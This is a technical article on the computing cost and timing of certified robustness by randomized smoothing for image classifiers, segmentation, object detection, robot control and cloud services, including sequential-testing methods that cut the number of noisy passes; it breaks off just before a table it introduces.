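| Noise | CIFAR-10, time per image | ImageNet, time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian, fresh for each image | 9.82 s | 8.65 s |
| Exact method, fresh for each image | 31.70 s | 129 s |
| Exact method, reused across images | 9.87 s | 8.67 s |

Reuse made the exact method about fifteen times as fast on ImageNet, but still no faster than smoothing with standard noise. Generating ordinary Gaussian noise on a GPU evidently takes almost no time compared with running the network, so reuse would barely speed up standard randomized smoothing.

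The fast schedule doesn't suit a live system either, because it requires having all the images in advance. Voráček and Hein drew one batch of noise, applied it to every test image and only then drew the next. When they saved the noise to files and reloaded it for each image, ImageNet took 12.36 seconds, 43% longer than with fresh Gaussian noise. A small set of noise patterns could stay in the GPU's memory, since a hundred patterns of ImageNet size take only 60 MB at 32 bits, but 100,000 would take 60 GB.

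When the noise is reused, each certificate is still valid with probability 1 − α, but Voráček and Hein point out that failures on different images are no longer independent. The expected number of failures stays the same, but one unlucky set of noise patterns can make many certificates wrong at once. In a vehicle, the same mistake could recur in consecutive frames while the scene barely changes.

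The danger is greater if an attacker learns the patterns. PREDICT and CERTIFY limit the chance of error only for an input chosen without knowledge of the noise. In the earlier example, where a perturbation of length 0.3 leaves at least 75% of passes on the original label, the chance that this label gets no more than 50 of 100 fresh votes is below one in a million. With known patterns, the hundred votes are a fixed function of the image. The attacker can calculate how each vote responds to each pixel and search an enormous number of perturbations for one that moves these hundred copies across the boundary. Such a perturbation may exist because the one-in-a-million chance applies to each perturbation separately.

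Fixed patterns also help an attacker who can only submit images and see the labels. The same image always gets the same label, which makes it easier to trace where the label changes.

Fresh noise prevents this only if the attacker cannot predict it. Voráček and Hein recommend cryptographically secure random number generators, whose output no practical statistical test can distinguish from true randomness. Ordinary generators for simulations lack this assurance.

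### Low-precision arithmetic

Research code usually stores each of a network's numbers in 32 bits. Running the network with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, known as quantization, lets a chip fit more arithmetic into the same area and move less data, which raises S for every noisy pass.

Networks usually lose little accuracy on ordinary images when they run in 8-bit arithmetic. Shojaei and colleagues require 8-bit and other reduced versions to keep 99.9% of the 32-bit accuracy in two of their tasks and 99% in the third. They warn that larger losses would be unsafe in a vehicle. The chip maker D-Robotics publishes nuScenes scores for four driving models, and 8-bit arithmetic lowered the main detection score by 0.4% to 0.8%.

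Those figures don't apply to certificates, because an 8-bit network is a different base classifier. It labels some noisy copies near a decision boundary differently, which changes p_A and can change the smoothed classifier's label. Losing a few votes shrinks the radius most when the radius is large. At σ = 0.5, a p_A of 99.9% gives a radius of 1.55. If 8-bit arithmetic switches one pass in a hundred from the top label to another, p_A falls to 98.9% and the radius to 1.15. The same loss from a p_A of 90% lowers the radius only from 0.64 to 0.61.

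The radius formula holds for an 8-bit network too, as long as the operator certifies the version that will run.

Noise also makes 8-bit input coarser. At σ = 0.5, pixel values that started between 0 and 1 mostly lie between −1.5 and 2.5 after noise is added. Spreading 256 levels over that range makes each level about four times as wide as an ordinary brightness step. A range chosen from clean images would cut off much of the noise, so developers need to choose it from noisy images.

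Rounding error is a separate problem, which Voráček and Hein put at about 10⁻⁸ for 32-bit numbers and 10⁻⁴ for 16-bit ones. They considered rounding the noisy image to steps of about 0.01, so that such errors would rarely reach the network. This would fully protect about 86% of noisy ImageNet copies with 32-bit numbers, but with 16-bit numbers around 1,500 of the 150,528 values in each copy would still lie close enough to a rounding boundary for the error to matter. Their whole-number method avoids the problem because it does no rounded addition before the pixels reach the network. On the CIFAR-10 networks in their main comparison, its certified accuracy was within 0.4 percentage points of the standard method's, so rounding seems to matter little unless somebody builds a network to exploit it.

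In 2021, Haowen Lin and colleagues went further and proposed randomized smoothing that uses only integer arithmetic, for embedded chips. They replaced Gaussian noise with a distribution over whole numbers and calculated the radius from that distribution. Voráček and Hein object that this method can only certify radii in whole steps. At σ = 1, for example, the radius can be 1 or 2 but not 1.41, the approximate length of a change of one step in each of two pixels.

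Voráček and Hein also found a gap in the proof. It assumes that each value of p_A defines a different region of noise, with exactly that probability. With whole-number noise, two values of p_A can define the same region, which can't have both probabilities. Voráček and Hein could not confirm that the certificates are correct. They add that the method doesn't cover some modern networks, including transformers. Their own sampler avoids the flawed step by rounding ordinary Gaussian noise to whole numbers, so the original theorem still applies. The network can use any precision the chip offers.

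## What delays have been measured in driving, robotics and online services?

Segmentation labels every pixel in an image, for example as road, car or pedestrian. Certified segmentation of street photographs took between 70 seconds and 17 minutes per image, while the same network without smoothing took 0.4 to 9 seconds. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, measured these times on one RTX 2080 Ti, the consumer graphics card that Cohen and colleagues had used for CIFAR-10.

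Two other studies of perception report computation in passes rather than seconds. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) certified object detectors, which draw labelled boxes around the things in an image. *COMMIT* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2024) certified detectors that combine a camera with lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. None of the three studies involved driving a real vehicle; two used stored data and the third used a simulator.

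| Study | Task and data | Passes (n) | Hardware | Time per input | Time without smoothing | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer and colleagues | Pixel labels, stored street images, full scale | 100 | One RTX 2080 Ti | 93 s | 0.52 s | Radius 0.17 |
| Fischer and colleagues | The same, quarter scale | 500 | One RTX 2080 Ti | 229 s | 0.37 s | Radius 0.41 |
| Fischer and colleagues | The same, several scales averaged | 100 | One RTX 2080 Ti | 1,041 s | 9.0 s | Radius 0.17 |
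| Fischer and colleagues | Pixel labels, stored everyday photographs | 100 | One RTX 2080 Ti | 18.5 s | 0.18 s | Radius 0.17 |
| Fischer and colleagues | Part labels, stored 3D shapes | 1,000 | One RTX 2080 Ti | 54 s | 0.57 s | Radius 0.17 |
| Chiang and colleagues | Object boxes, stored everyday photographs | 2,000 | Not given | 2,000 times one run | Not given | Radius 0.36 |
| Huang and colleagues | Box around the car ahead, simulated camera and lidar | 600,000 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Any rotation of that car up to 30° |

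### Why many outputs are harder than one

A segmentation network returns 2,097,152 labels for a street image of 1,024 × 2,048 pixels. Running it on one noisy copy of the image gives one vote for every pixel, so the same hundred copies can be used for all the pixels. The difficulty is making a statement that holds for all the pixels at once.

Running CERTIFY on the complete set of labels as a single class fails because two noisy passes almost never agree on every pixel, so no class would win a majority. Certifying each pixel separately and reporting the smallest radius also fails, because a single unstable pixel on the edge of a car forces an abstention for the whole image.

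Fischer and colleagues instead let the system abstain on individual pixels. In their procedure, SegCertify, the operator picks a threshold τ of at least one half, and the system returns a pixel's label only if the votes show that the label's probability exceeds τ. Every returned label then has the same radius, σΦ⁻¹(τ), which is 0.17 for σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75.

The chance of error also builds up across pixels. At α = 0.001 for each pixel, as many as 2,097 pixels per image could be falsely certified on average. The simplest way to keep the chance of even one false certificate in the image below 0.001 is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of pixels, giving about 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each. With τ = 0.75 and 100 passes, this raises the votes needed to certify a pixel's label from 89 to 98.

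Holm's correction, which Fischer and colleagues used for their main results, is slightly more lenient. It tests the clearest pixels first and divides α only by the number of pixels remaining. Once 77% of the pixels have passed, 97 votes are enough for the next. They also describe a weaker guarantee that allows a fixed number of false pixels.

Two million outputs do not require two million times as many passes. If all votes agree, the smallest n that certifies N pixels is

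n = ln(N/α) / ln(1/τ)

rounded up, which gives 25 passes for one label and 75 for the whole street image. A larger radius costs more than a larger number of pixels. At τ = 0.95, the image needs 419 unanimous votes, so 100 passes would certify nothing, and Fischer and colleagues ran 500. Their measurements show the same limit: with 300 passes, accuracy declined slowly up to τ = 0.92 and then collapsed. The formula puts the ceiling for 300 passes at 0.93.

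The resulting guarantee is narrow because the radius limits the combined change across the whole image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.17 allows an attacker to change one value by 43 brightness steps. An attacker who changes all 6.3 million values of a street image equally can move each by less than a fiftieth of a step.

### Where the 93 seconds go

For a single label, computing the final statistics takes almost no time. For segmentation at n = 100, Fischer and colleagues spent an average of 30 seconds computing the test results for all the pixels in an image. This figure must come from the street images, since the smaller photographs took less than 20 seconds in total at any single scale.

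Most of those 30 seconds are avoidable. The test result depends only on the number of votes for the pixel's label, which ranges from 0 to 100, so a program could calculate all 101 results once and look them up. The team writes that it did not optimise its code for speed, apart from using the largest batch that would fit.

Most of the remaining 63 seconds went to 110 passes, ten to choose the labels and a hundred to test them. That is 0.57 seconds per pass, compared with 0.52 seconds for a single ordinary run, so batching saved no time here. The passes alone would have to run more than 900 times faster to meet the 67-millisecond limit for a vehicle camera.

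Shrinking the image to a quarter of its width and height left the network a sixteenth of the pixels to process, but cut the time only from 93 to 70 seconds. The program still enlarges every result to full size before counting votes, so shrinking the image doesn't reduce that part of the work.

Half scale was the better compromise. It took 76 seconds, labelled 88% of pixels correctly, the same share as at full scale, and abstained on 6% of pixels instead of 11%. Its score on a stricter measure, which weights rare classes equally with common ones, was 0.54 instead of 0.59. With σ = 0.5, full-scale accuracy dropped to 34%, while half-scale accuracy was still 86%. Fischer and colleagues attribute this to the shrinking step, which removes part of the noise.

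A network trained without noise labelled 97% of the pixels correctly. The abstentions occur mainly at the boundaries between classes, such as the outline of a pedestrian in traffic. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) builds on SegCertify with a method that gives unstable pixels a coarser label instead of none. For example, it might label a pixel "vehicle" without specifying the type.

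Batching did help with 3D shapes. The network had to assign each of a shape's 2,048 points to a part, such as the wing of an aeroplane. A single pass took 0.57 seconds, while 1,100 noisy passes took 54 seconds, or about 0.05 seconds each. The shapes were computer-drawn objects, not lidar scans of a street. Even so, the system abstained on 32% of the points when it used only their positions. Noise can move a point to another part of the object, where a different label may be correct, so the votes split more often than they do for pixels.

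SegCertify has no fast counterpart to PREDICT. Prediction and certification both have to establish that a label's probability exceeds τ, so the only way to get faster answers is to accept a smaller n and a larger α.

### Boxes need medians instead of votes

An object detector returns four coordinates for each box as well as a label. Noisy passes rarely return exactly the same coordinates, so votes can't be counted as they are for labels. Averaging the coordinates would give a weak guarantee, because an attacker who affects a few passes could shift the average by pushing the coordinates from those passes to the far edge of the image.

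Chiang and colleagues used the median, the middle value when all results are sorted. A few extreme results barely move it. If a perturbation is shorter than ε, the median after the attack lies between two percentiles of the original results:

Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ)

With σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36, the exact limits are the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. After 2,000 passes, the program sorts the 2,000 values of each coordinate and takes the middle one as its answer. It uses roughly the 100th and 1,900th values as limits, which are slightly wider than the exact ones to allow for sampling error.

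The team required 99.999% confidence for every limit. An image with ten boxes has a hundred limits, counting each label as a fifth coordinate, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 0.001. At 99.999% confidence, any finite limit requires at least about 150 passes.

The program also has to match the boxes from one pass to those from the next. Detectors return a list of varying length in no fixed order. If one noisy copy produces an extra box labeled "dog" at the top of the list, every later box moves down a place and the program compares a car with a bicycle. Chiang and colleagues sorted the boxes by position and grouped them by label and by region of the image, so that an extra box shifts only the boxes in its own group.

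They tested the method with the detector YOLOv3 on 5,000 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. Even without an attack, average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are right, fell from 49% to 32%. The certified score was about 4%. The team calls this "far below the requirements of real-world applications".

The true robustness may be considerably higher. An attack on the smoothed detector reduced the share of objects it found by only 1.1%, which Chiang and colleagues take as a sign that their limits are loose. But the attack took only 20 steps and estimated its direction from five noisy copies at a time, so a stronger attack might make the detector miss more objects.

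The factor of 2,000 includes only the repeated sampling. Because the detector had never seen noisy images in training, each copy also went through a denoiser, a second network that removes most of the noise. Without the denoiser, the ordinary score was 9% and the certified score was 0.4%. A live system would have to run both networks in every pass.

The median also works for forecasts of where a pedestrian will walk, since these are lists of coordinates. Each future position would get its own limits, and all the limits must hold at once for the planned path to be safe. A forecasting network that takes a short list of past positions needs less computation per pass than one that takes an image, but errors in its limits still accumulate over the path.

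### Camera and lidar in a simulator

When a car turns, thousands of pixels change at once, far more than a Euclidean radius of 0.36 allows. Huang and colleagues therefore certified a range of movements instead of a range of pixel changes. They used CARLA, an open driving simulator, and placed a car in front of the test vehicle in 62 scenes that differed in place, colour and surroundings.

For a rotation of up to 30° in either direction, the procedure works as follows:

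1. The simulator produces the camera image and the lidar points for the car at steps of 0.1°, which divides the range into 600 intervals.
2. The program measures how much the image and the points differ between neighbouring angles.
3. At each angle, it runs the detector on 1,000 noisy copies and sorts the results.
4. It uses a percentile below the median as a lower limit. The larger the differences in step 2, the lower the percentile.
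5. The lowest limit across all angles becomes the guarantee for the whole range.

If M_x is the largest change in the image between any angle and the nearest tested one, and M_p is the same for the lidar points, the percentile in step 4 is

Φ(−√(M_x²/σ_x² + M_p²/σ_p²))

where σ_x and σ_p are the noise levels for the two sensors. Finer angles make M_x and M_p smaller and the guarantee stronger, but every additional angle costs another 1,000 passes.

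Each scene takes 600,000 passes, so all 62 scenes take 37 million per detector. A second test moved the car from 10 to 15 metres away in one-centimetre steps, which added 500,000 passes per scene. Huang and colleagues report neither run time nor hardware in the conference version. Their camera images had only 64 × 87 pixels, about a 1,500th of the 3,840 × 2,160 pixels in the vehicle benchmark, so the same number of passes would take more computation with a full-size camera.

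A vehicle could not produce this certificate on the road even with unlimited computing power. The method requires camera and lidar readings of the car at each of the 600 angles, but on the road the sensors record it at only one. Huang and colleagues therefore expect certification to happen before deployment. They call the smoothed detector efficient in service, citing Cohen and colleagues, but they did not time it.

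The introduction to the earlier version presents the results as 100% certified detection and 53% certified box accuracy. Those figures come from different detectors:

| Detector | Sensors | Certified to detect the car | Certified box overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 76% | 0% |
| SECOND | Lidar | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50% | 53% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% |

The percentages are shares of the 62 scenes at rotations up to 30°. Detection requires a confidence of at least 0.8, and a box is accurate enough if the volume it shares with the true box is at least half of their combined volume. FocalsConv is guaranteed to detect the car in every scene but has no guarantee about the car's location. Only CLOCs has certified boxes, in about half the scenes.

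The conference version also reports a certified detection rate of 99.71% for a fifth detector, MVX-Net. That number must be an error, since no count out of 62 scenes gives 99.71% and the smoothed detector scored only 93.55% under an actual attack.

The guarantee has a failure probability of 5%, fifty times the usual 0.1%. It also assumes that any two inputs within a small interval differ by no more than the two at its ends. The team checked this on randomly chosen angles but did not prove it.

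For smaller rotations, the researchers compared steps of 0.1° with a finer division into 600 intervals. At 10° in either direction, the 0.1° steps gave the same certified results with only 200 intervals, a third of the passes.

### Stickers, and what specialists want improved

The best-known attacks on driving systems use stickers, which change a few pixels completely. The certificates above cover small changes anywhere in the image. If a sticker covers 2% of a 224 × 224 image and changes each value under it by half the brightness range, the perturbation has a length of about 27, well above 1.91, the largest radius CERTIFY can return with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 passes.

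Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues surveyed 17 certified defences that protect vehicle perception against adversarial stickers in *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (February 2023). The best performers needed 10 to 100 times the computation of an undefended network, which Xiang and colleagues warn might keep them out of real-time systems such as vehicles.

That is still far fewer than 100,000 passes, because these defences do not sample. Derandomized smoothing, one family of them, runs the network on one strip of the image at a time and counts the predicted labels. A sticker of known size can touch only a limited number of strips, so it cannot change the result if the top label leads by enough. Because the program tries every strip, it does not need thousands of votes and the guarantee has no failure probability.

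Another family of defences masks parts of the image and checks whether the label changes. PatchCleanser, one of these, lost only about 1% of accuracy on unattacked ImageNet images. Defences that process small image regions in a single network run avoid nearly all the extra computation, but they reach only about 50% to 70% accuracy on ImageNet, while undefended networks exceed 80%.

Xiang and colleagues want researchers to improve robustness, ordinary accuracy and computational efficiency together, since each existing technique sacrifices at least one of them. They ask, for example, whether a program could approximate the results for many masked images without running the network on each. They also note that most work covers image classification, while a vehicle has to detect and track objects, label pixels (segmentation) and locate itself. The only segmentation defence in their survey had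 low robustness, low accuracy and a large overhead.

Most of the defences also assume a single small sticker. A real attacker could use several, and a sticker grows in the image as the vehicle approaches. Even a perfect certificate for one perception network would not cover the planning software that acts on its output, and the survey lists certifying the complete driving system as an open problem.

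### Robots that see and act

A robot's camera shakes and tilts as the robot moves. Smoothing can protect against this motion if the noise is added to the camera's position or angle instead of the pixel values. Fischer and colleagues used this approach on 3D shapes, adding random rotations, and labelled 69% of points correctly with a guarantee against rotation. Rotating the points takes very little arithmetic.

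A camera image is harder to shift to a new viewpoint. Software can simulate a pure camera rotation by warping the image, except at the edges, but a sideways movement reveals surfaces missing from the original image. Each noisy pass would then require rendering a new view from a 3D model of the room, as well as running the network. A team can prepare this in advance for a mapped building, but not for a robot entering an unfamiliar room.

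Controllers have a tighter time limit. A controller that makes 50 decisions a second has 20 milliseconds for each one. At the 2019 speed, that is enough for 18 passes through ResNet-50, if the rest of the software takes no time. Many control networks are smaller and faster, but a controller cannot save time by batching several decisions together, because the next image depends on the action it takes now.

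Certifying every decision can protect a whole episode. Suppose a robot chooses among a few fixed actions, such as left, right and stop. If the perturbation at the first step is within the certified radius, the action stays the same. The robot then reaches the position it would have reached without the attack, and the same reasoning applies to each later step.

A ten-second episode contains 500 decisions. To keep the total failure probability at 0.001, each decision can have a failure probability of at most 0.000002, which raises the minimum for CERTIFY from ten unanimous votes to 19. That increase is small, but a single abstention prevents certification of the whole episode, and the smallest of the 500 radii limits the protection that can be certified for it.

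The alternative needs only one noisy pass per decision. The controller adds fresh noise to each observation and acts on the result without a vote. Engineers run many complete episodes beforehand and count how often the robot succeeds, so that each episode serves as one vote. If p is a lower bound on the success rate, an attacker whose perturbations over the whole episode have a combined length of d cannot push the rate below

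Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

This is the formula for a single image, applied to the noise of all steps joined into one list. Aounon Kumar, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proved in 2021 that it also holds against an attacker who watches the robot and adapts at every step.

If the robot succeeds in 950 of 1,000 test episodes, the lower bound on its success rate is about 92.5% at α = 0.001. An attack of combined length σ then leaves a success rate of at least 67%. That attack is 0.045σ per step if it is spread evenly over 500 steps. The tests take 2.8 hours if each episode lasts ten seconds, though a simulator may run them faster.

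Once deployed, this controller is as fast as an ordinary one, apart from the time it takes to generate the noise. But the guarantee covers only the success rate over episodes like those in the test, not the outcome of the episode in progress. The robot also acts on a single noisy image at each step, so its control may be less steady than if it took a vote over several noisy copies.

### When one request becomes a hundred paid calls

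A company that buys image recognition from a cloud service cannot retrain the service's network on noisy images. Denoised smoothing makes retraining unnecessary by cleaning each noisy copy of an image before the network classifies it. Hadi Salman and colleagues applied the method to commercial image-recognition services in 2020. The customer adds the noise, runs the denoiser and sends the cleaned copies to the service, which treats each one as an ordinary request.

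The service also charges for each one. The table assumes a price of $1 per 1,000 images, chosen for easy arithmetic, and a customer with 10,000 images a day.

| Passes (n) | Cost per image | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.001 | $10 |
| 11 | $0.011 | $110 |
| 100 | $0.10 | $1,000 |
| 1,000 | $1 | $10,000 |
| 100,000 | $100 | $1 million |

Smoothing can become too expensive before it becomes too slow, because a large service can process the copies at the same time. If one call takes 200 milliseconds and the service accepts a hundred calls at once, the customer may have most of the votes after little more than 200 milliseconds, but the bill is still a hundred times as high. A volume discount would have to reach 99% before a hundred calls cost as much as one.

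Some delay remains even when all the calls run in parallel. If 1% of calls are slow and the delays are independent, a hundred calls will include at least one slow one 63% of the time. A service that limits a customer to ten calls a second would take ten seconds to return a hundred votes. The client also has to upload the noisy copies. A hundred uncompressed images of 224 × 224 pixels come to 15 MB, and 100,000 come to 15 GB.

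Malware scanners and network filters need a different kind of noise, because Gaussian noise would make a program's bytes meaningless. Fischer and colleagues mention a 2020 scheme for discrete data by Aleksandar Bojchevski and colleagues. The computation still grows with n, so a filter that classifies 10,000 connections a second would have to run a million passes a second at n = 100. A scanner that checks an occasional download has more time per file, and its owner pays for computing rather than for calls.

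The provider of an image-recognition service could offer smoothing far more cheaply than its customers can build it from individual requests. Voráček and Hein timed 100,000 ResNet-50 passes on a V100 at 87 seconds. If such a card rents for $1 an hour, also an assumed price, the certificate costs about 2.4 cents in computing time, compared with $100 in separately billed calls.

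## Can a certificate be reached with fewer passes on easy inputs?

CERTIFY runs 100,000 passes on every input, whether the votes are unanimous or evenly split. An operator who only needs to know whether the radius reaches a fixed threshold can usually stop much sooner, because once that is established, further passes only tighten the bound. At σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.25 requires a top-class probability of at least Φ(0.25/0.5), or 0.6915. At α = 0.001, 19 unanimous votes are enough to establish that. A radius of 1.0 requires a probability of 0.9772, which takes 301 unanimous votes.

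Inputs that clearly fail also need few passes. If only 50 of the first 100 votes go to the top label, its probability is almost certainly below 0.6915, and more passes won't produce the certificate. According to Voráček, deciding whether an input reaches a given radius is by far the most common task in robustness research.

### Why CERTIFY can't check after every vote

The Clopper–Pearson bound's 0.001 chance of error covers a single calculation, with the number of passes chosen in advance. Computing the bound after each vote and stopping once it passes the threshold would save passes on easy inputs, but each extra check adds to the chance that a lucky run of votes produces a false certificate.

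Suppose that exactly half of all noisy passes return one label and half return another, so that no radius above zero is valid. Ten unanimous votes for the first label would still produce a certificate, with probability 0.00098. If one of those ten votes is for the second label, the operator can keep sampling and obtain a certificate with 13 matching votes out of 14, which adds 0.00061 to the probability of a false certificate. By the eighteenth vote, that probability has reached 0.0019, nearly twice the permitted α. If the operator keeps sampling indefinitely, a false certificate is certain to appear eventually.

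Running CERTIFY again with more passes after a near miss has the same flaw, because the first run already used all of α. The same problem arises outside smoothing. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of how neural networks work internally, warns that ordinary confidence intervals are no longer guaranteed to hold if researchers look at their results after 100, 500 and 1,000 trials and then decide whether to continue.

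### A few planned checks

One fix is to plan a small number of checks and divide α among them. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) used four stages of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 passes. After choosing the label from a separate sample of 100, the program draws fresh votes at each stage and computes lower and upper bounds on p_A. If the lower bound is high enough for the required radius, it issues the certificate. If the upper bound is too low, it abstains. Otherwise it moves to the next stage, or abstains if there are none left.

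Each stage issues a false certificate with probability at most α/4, so the total probability stays within α. The last stage uses 120,000 passes instead of 100,000 to make up for this stricter limit.

On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, with one 110-layer network and a required radius of 0.25, the program settled 75% of images in the first stage and 97% before the last. It averaged about 4,900 passes per image, a twentyfold reduction. With a required radius of 0.75, the reduction was only sixfold. Even 1,000 unanimous votes cannot establish that radius at this noise level, so the first two stages can reject images but not certify them.

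Horváth and colleagues designed the stages to offset the extra computation that ensembles need. An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks, which makes its answers steadier under noise. In one example with 1,000 passes, replacing one network with 50 raised the expected radius by 191%, while running 50 times as many passes through the single network raised it by only 28%. A better base classifier therefore helps contested inputs more than extra sampling does.

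The program can also reduce computation by skipping the rest of the ensemble when the first few networks agree on a noisy copy. For ten networks at a radius of 0.25, this gave no further speedup. Certification was 68 times as fast with the stages alone and 67 times as fast with both methods. At a radius of 0.75, skipping networks raised the speedup from sixfold to tenfold. Each pass through the ensemble takes up to ten network runs, so with a 67-fold speedup, certifying the ensemble takes about 15% of the computation needed to certify one network with CERTIFY.

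### Confidence sequences

The four-stage scheme discards the votes from earlier stages and can stop at only four points. Voráček instead uses a confidence sequence, which gives an interval for p_A after every vote. With probability at least 1 − α, all of these intervals contain p_A at the same time, so the program can check the interval after each vote and stop whenever the answer is clear.

He builds the sequence in two ways. The first still divides α among separate Clopper–Pearson intervals, but computes them only after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 votes and so on. He assigns α/(k(k + 1)) to the kth interval, so the total never exceeds α, however long the sequence runs. Between checks, the program keeps using the last interval, which remains valid. A new one would not be much narrower, because the number of votes has less than doubled.

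Voráček proves that this version is optimal up to a constant factor. After t votes, the width of its interval shrinks like

√((log(1/α) + log log t)/t)

and no confidence sequence can shrink faster. If the program computed a new interval after every vote, with shares of α that fell steadily, log log t would become log t.

The second construction uses imaginary bets. To test whether p_A could equal some value p, the program starts with $1 and bets on each vote before seeing it. A correct bet on the top label multiplies the money staked by 1/p, and a correct bet on "any other label" multiplies it by 1/(1 − p). If p is the true value, these odds are fair and the expected profit is zero. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching 1/α dollars in a fair game is at most α, so the chance of reaching $1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000. The program can therefore rule out p once the money reaches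 1/α dollars.

After H of t votes have gone to the top label, the program puts the fraction (H + ½)/(t + 1) of its money on that label and the rest on the others. With the earlier threshold of 0.6915 and unanimous votes, the dollar grows to about $803 after 24 votes and $1,138 after 25, so the program stops at 25 and certifies a radius of 0.25.

The program does not have to run a separate game for every possible p, because the bets depend only on the votes and the values not yet ruled out always form a single interval. For a fixed threshold, it can calculate in advance how many votes the top label needs at each point, so each check takes one comparison.

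This table shows how many unanimous votes each rule needs at σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, not counting the passes that choose the label. In the fourth row, the nth check receives a share of α proportional to 1/n², a simple rule from *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that uses a cruder interval.

| Rule | Radius 0.25 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| One check, with n set in advance to the minimum | 19 | 301 |
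| Betting | 25 | 459 |
| Checks at 1, 2, 4, 8, … votes | 32 | 512 |
| Check after every vote, cruder interval | 90 | about 27,600 |
| Four stages of Horváth and colleagues | 100 | 1,100 |
| CERTIFY | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The minimum in the first row is of little use on its own, because a single dissenting vote would leave the operator with no certificate and no α left for further sampling.

Voráček compared the methods on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1 with a 40-layer network. The numbers are average passes per image. The last three rows come from the same experiment on a retrained copy of the network.

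| Network and method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network, four stages | 1,976 | 3,593 | 4,623 |
| First network, doubling checks | 635 | 2,557 | 2,670 |
| First network, betting | 531 | 2,169 | 2,130 |
| Retrained network, four stages | 4,150 | 2,266 | 4,760 |
| Retrained network, doubling checks | 2,665 | 1,674 | 3,717 |
| Retrained network, betting | 2,206 | 1,665 | 3,932 |

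For these runs, the program checked each time the number of votes had grown by 10%, rather than each time it had doubled. Betting usually needed the fewest passes, even though its interval shrinks more slowly in theory, and the method proven optimal did slightly worse in most of the tests. Betting used between 17% and 73% fewer passes than the four-stage method. Retraining the network changed the averages as much as switching methods did, so an operator should measure the saving on the network that will run.

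Betting reduced the running time by less than it reduced the number of passes. For the first network at a radius of 0.5, it cut the passes by a factor of 3.7 but the time only from 0.13 to 0.05 seconds per image. Voráček also filled each batch of 100 with copies of several undecided images. A busy server can do this too, but a program with a single image has to fill the batch with copies of that image, and stopping after 25 votes saves no time if the chip processes all 100 copies together.

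### Spending passes where the radius is large

Some operators want the radius itself, not a yes or no. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, let the operator set a maximum number of passes and the loss of radius that is acceptable compared with running them all. Before any input arrives, the program works out, for each possible vote share, the smallest number of passes that keeps the loss within this limit. The calculation takes less than a second and does not depend on the network or the data. Each input then goes through four steps:

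1. Run a pilot sample, set at 1% of the maximum, and note the leading label. With a maximum of 100,000, the pilot has 1,000 passes.
2. Compute a loose two-sided interval for p_A from the pilot votes.
3. Look up the number of passes for the lower and the upper end of the interval and take the larger number.
4. Run the remaining passes and compute the radius from all the votes, including those of the pilot.

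Choosing the number of passes to limit the loss of certified radius spends the most passes on inputs with unanimous votes, because they gain the most radius from extra passes. At σ = 0.5, with a maximum of 100,000 passes and a permitted radius loss of 0.05, an input with unanimous pilot votes needs about 67,000 passes, one with 90% agreement needs roughly 2,500, and one split evenly between two labels needs about 1,200, barely more than the pilot. With a fixed threshold, inputs with unanimous votes need the fewest passes.

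Chen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50 on one RTX 2080 Ti. With 100,000 passes per image, this took 962 minutes.

| σ | Permitted loss of radius | Average passes | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 32,992 | 317 min | 3.0 times |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 22,144 | 213 min | 4.5 times |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 25,987 | 250 min | 3.8 times |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 19,209 | 185 min | 5.2 times |

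Giving every image the same smaller number of passes was worse. At σ = 1 and about 19,400 passes each, the average radius was 0.903 instead of 0.943, and the largest loss of radius on any image was 0.43 instead of 0.10. No image kept a radius of 3.5, while the method of Chen and colleagues certified 13.4% of images at that radius. However, their method's certified accuracy was about one percentage point lower at the smallest radii.

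The statistical guarantee is weaker than CERTIFY's. The pilot votes help decide both the label and the number of passes, and step 4 then counts them again as if they were new, so strictly the final bound no longer guarantees a failure probability of 0.001. Leaving the pilot votes out of step 4 would fix this but require 1,000 extra passes. Voráček also points out that the method controls the loss of radius only approximately, whereas a program that uses a confidence sequence can run until the interval is as narrow as the operator requires.

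Even with a fivefold speed-up, certification is far too slow for a live system. The fastest setting took 22 seconds per image on average. At that setting, an image with unanimous votes took about 67,000 passes, or roughly 77 seconds, so some of the easiest images took the longest.

### Routing inputs to an ordinary network

In *Robust and Accurate*, Horváth and colleagues divide inputs between a smoothed classifier and a larger ordinary network. A selector sends an input to the smoothed classifier if the base classifier is confident about noisy copies of that input. Other inputs go to the ordinary network, whose answers have no certificate. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, with one setting, the selector sent 45% of unattacked images to the smoothed classifier. Accuracy rose from 57.2% to 80.0%, but certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 fell from 42.2% to 28.2%.

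The method does not reduce the number of passes. The selector has to be smoothed as well, because an attacker could otherwise steer an image to the unprotected network. The program therefore runs all the noisy passes before it can choose a network for the image. The selector and the smoothed classifier can use the same passes, but their two tests have to share the failure probability α.

A selector run once on each clean image could send more than half of the images straight to the ordinary network, but a small perturbation might change the selector's decision.

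### What happens at a deadline

All these savings are averages. When Horváth and colleagues applied their four stages to ImageNet with an ensemble of three ResNet-50 networks, they also recorded the stage at which each image finished. The column headings below give the total number of passes by the end of each stage, including the 100 used to choose the label.

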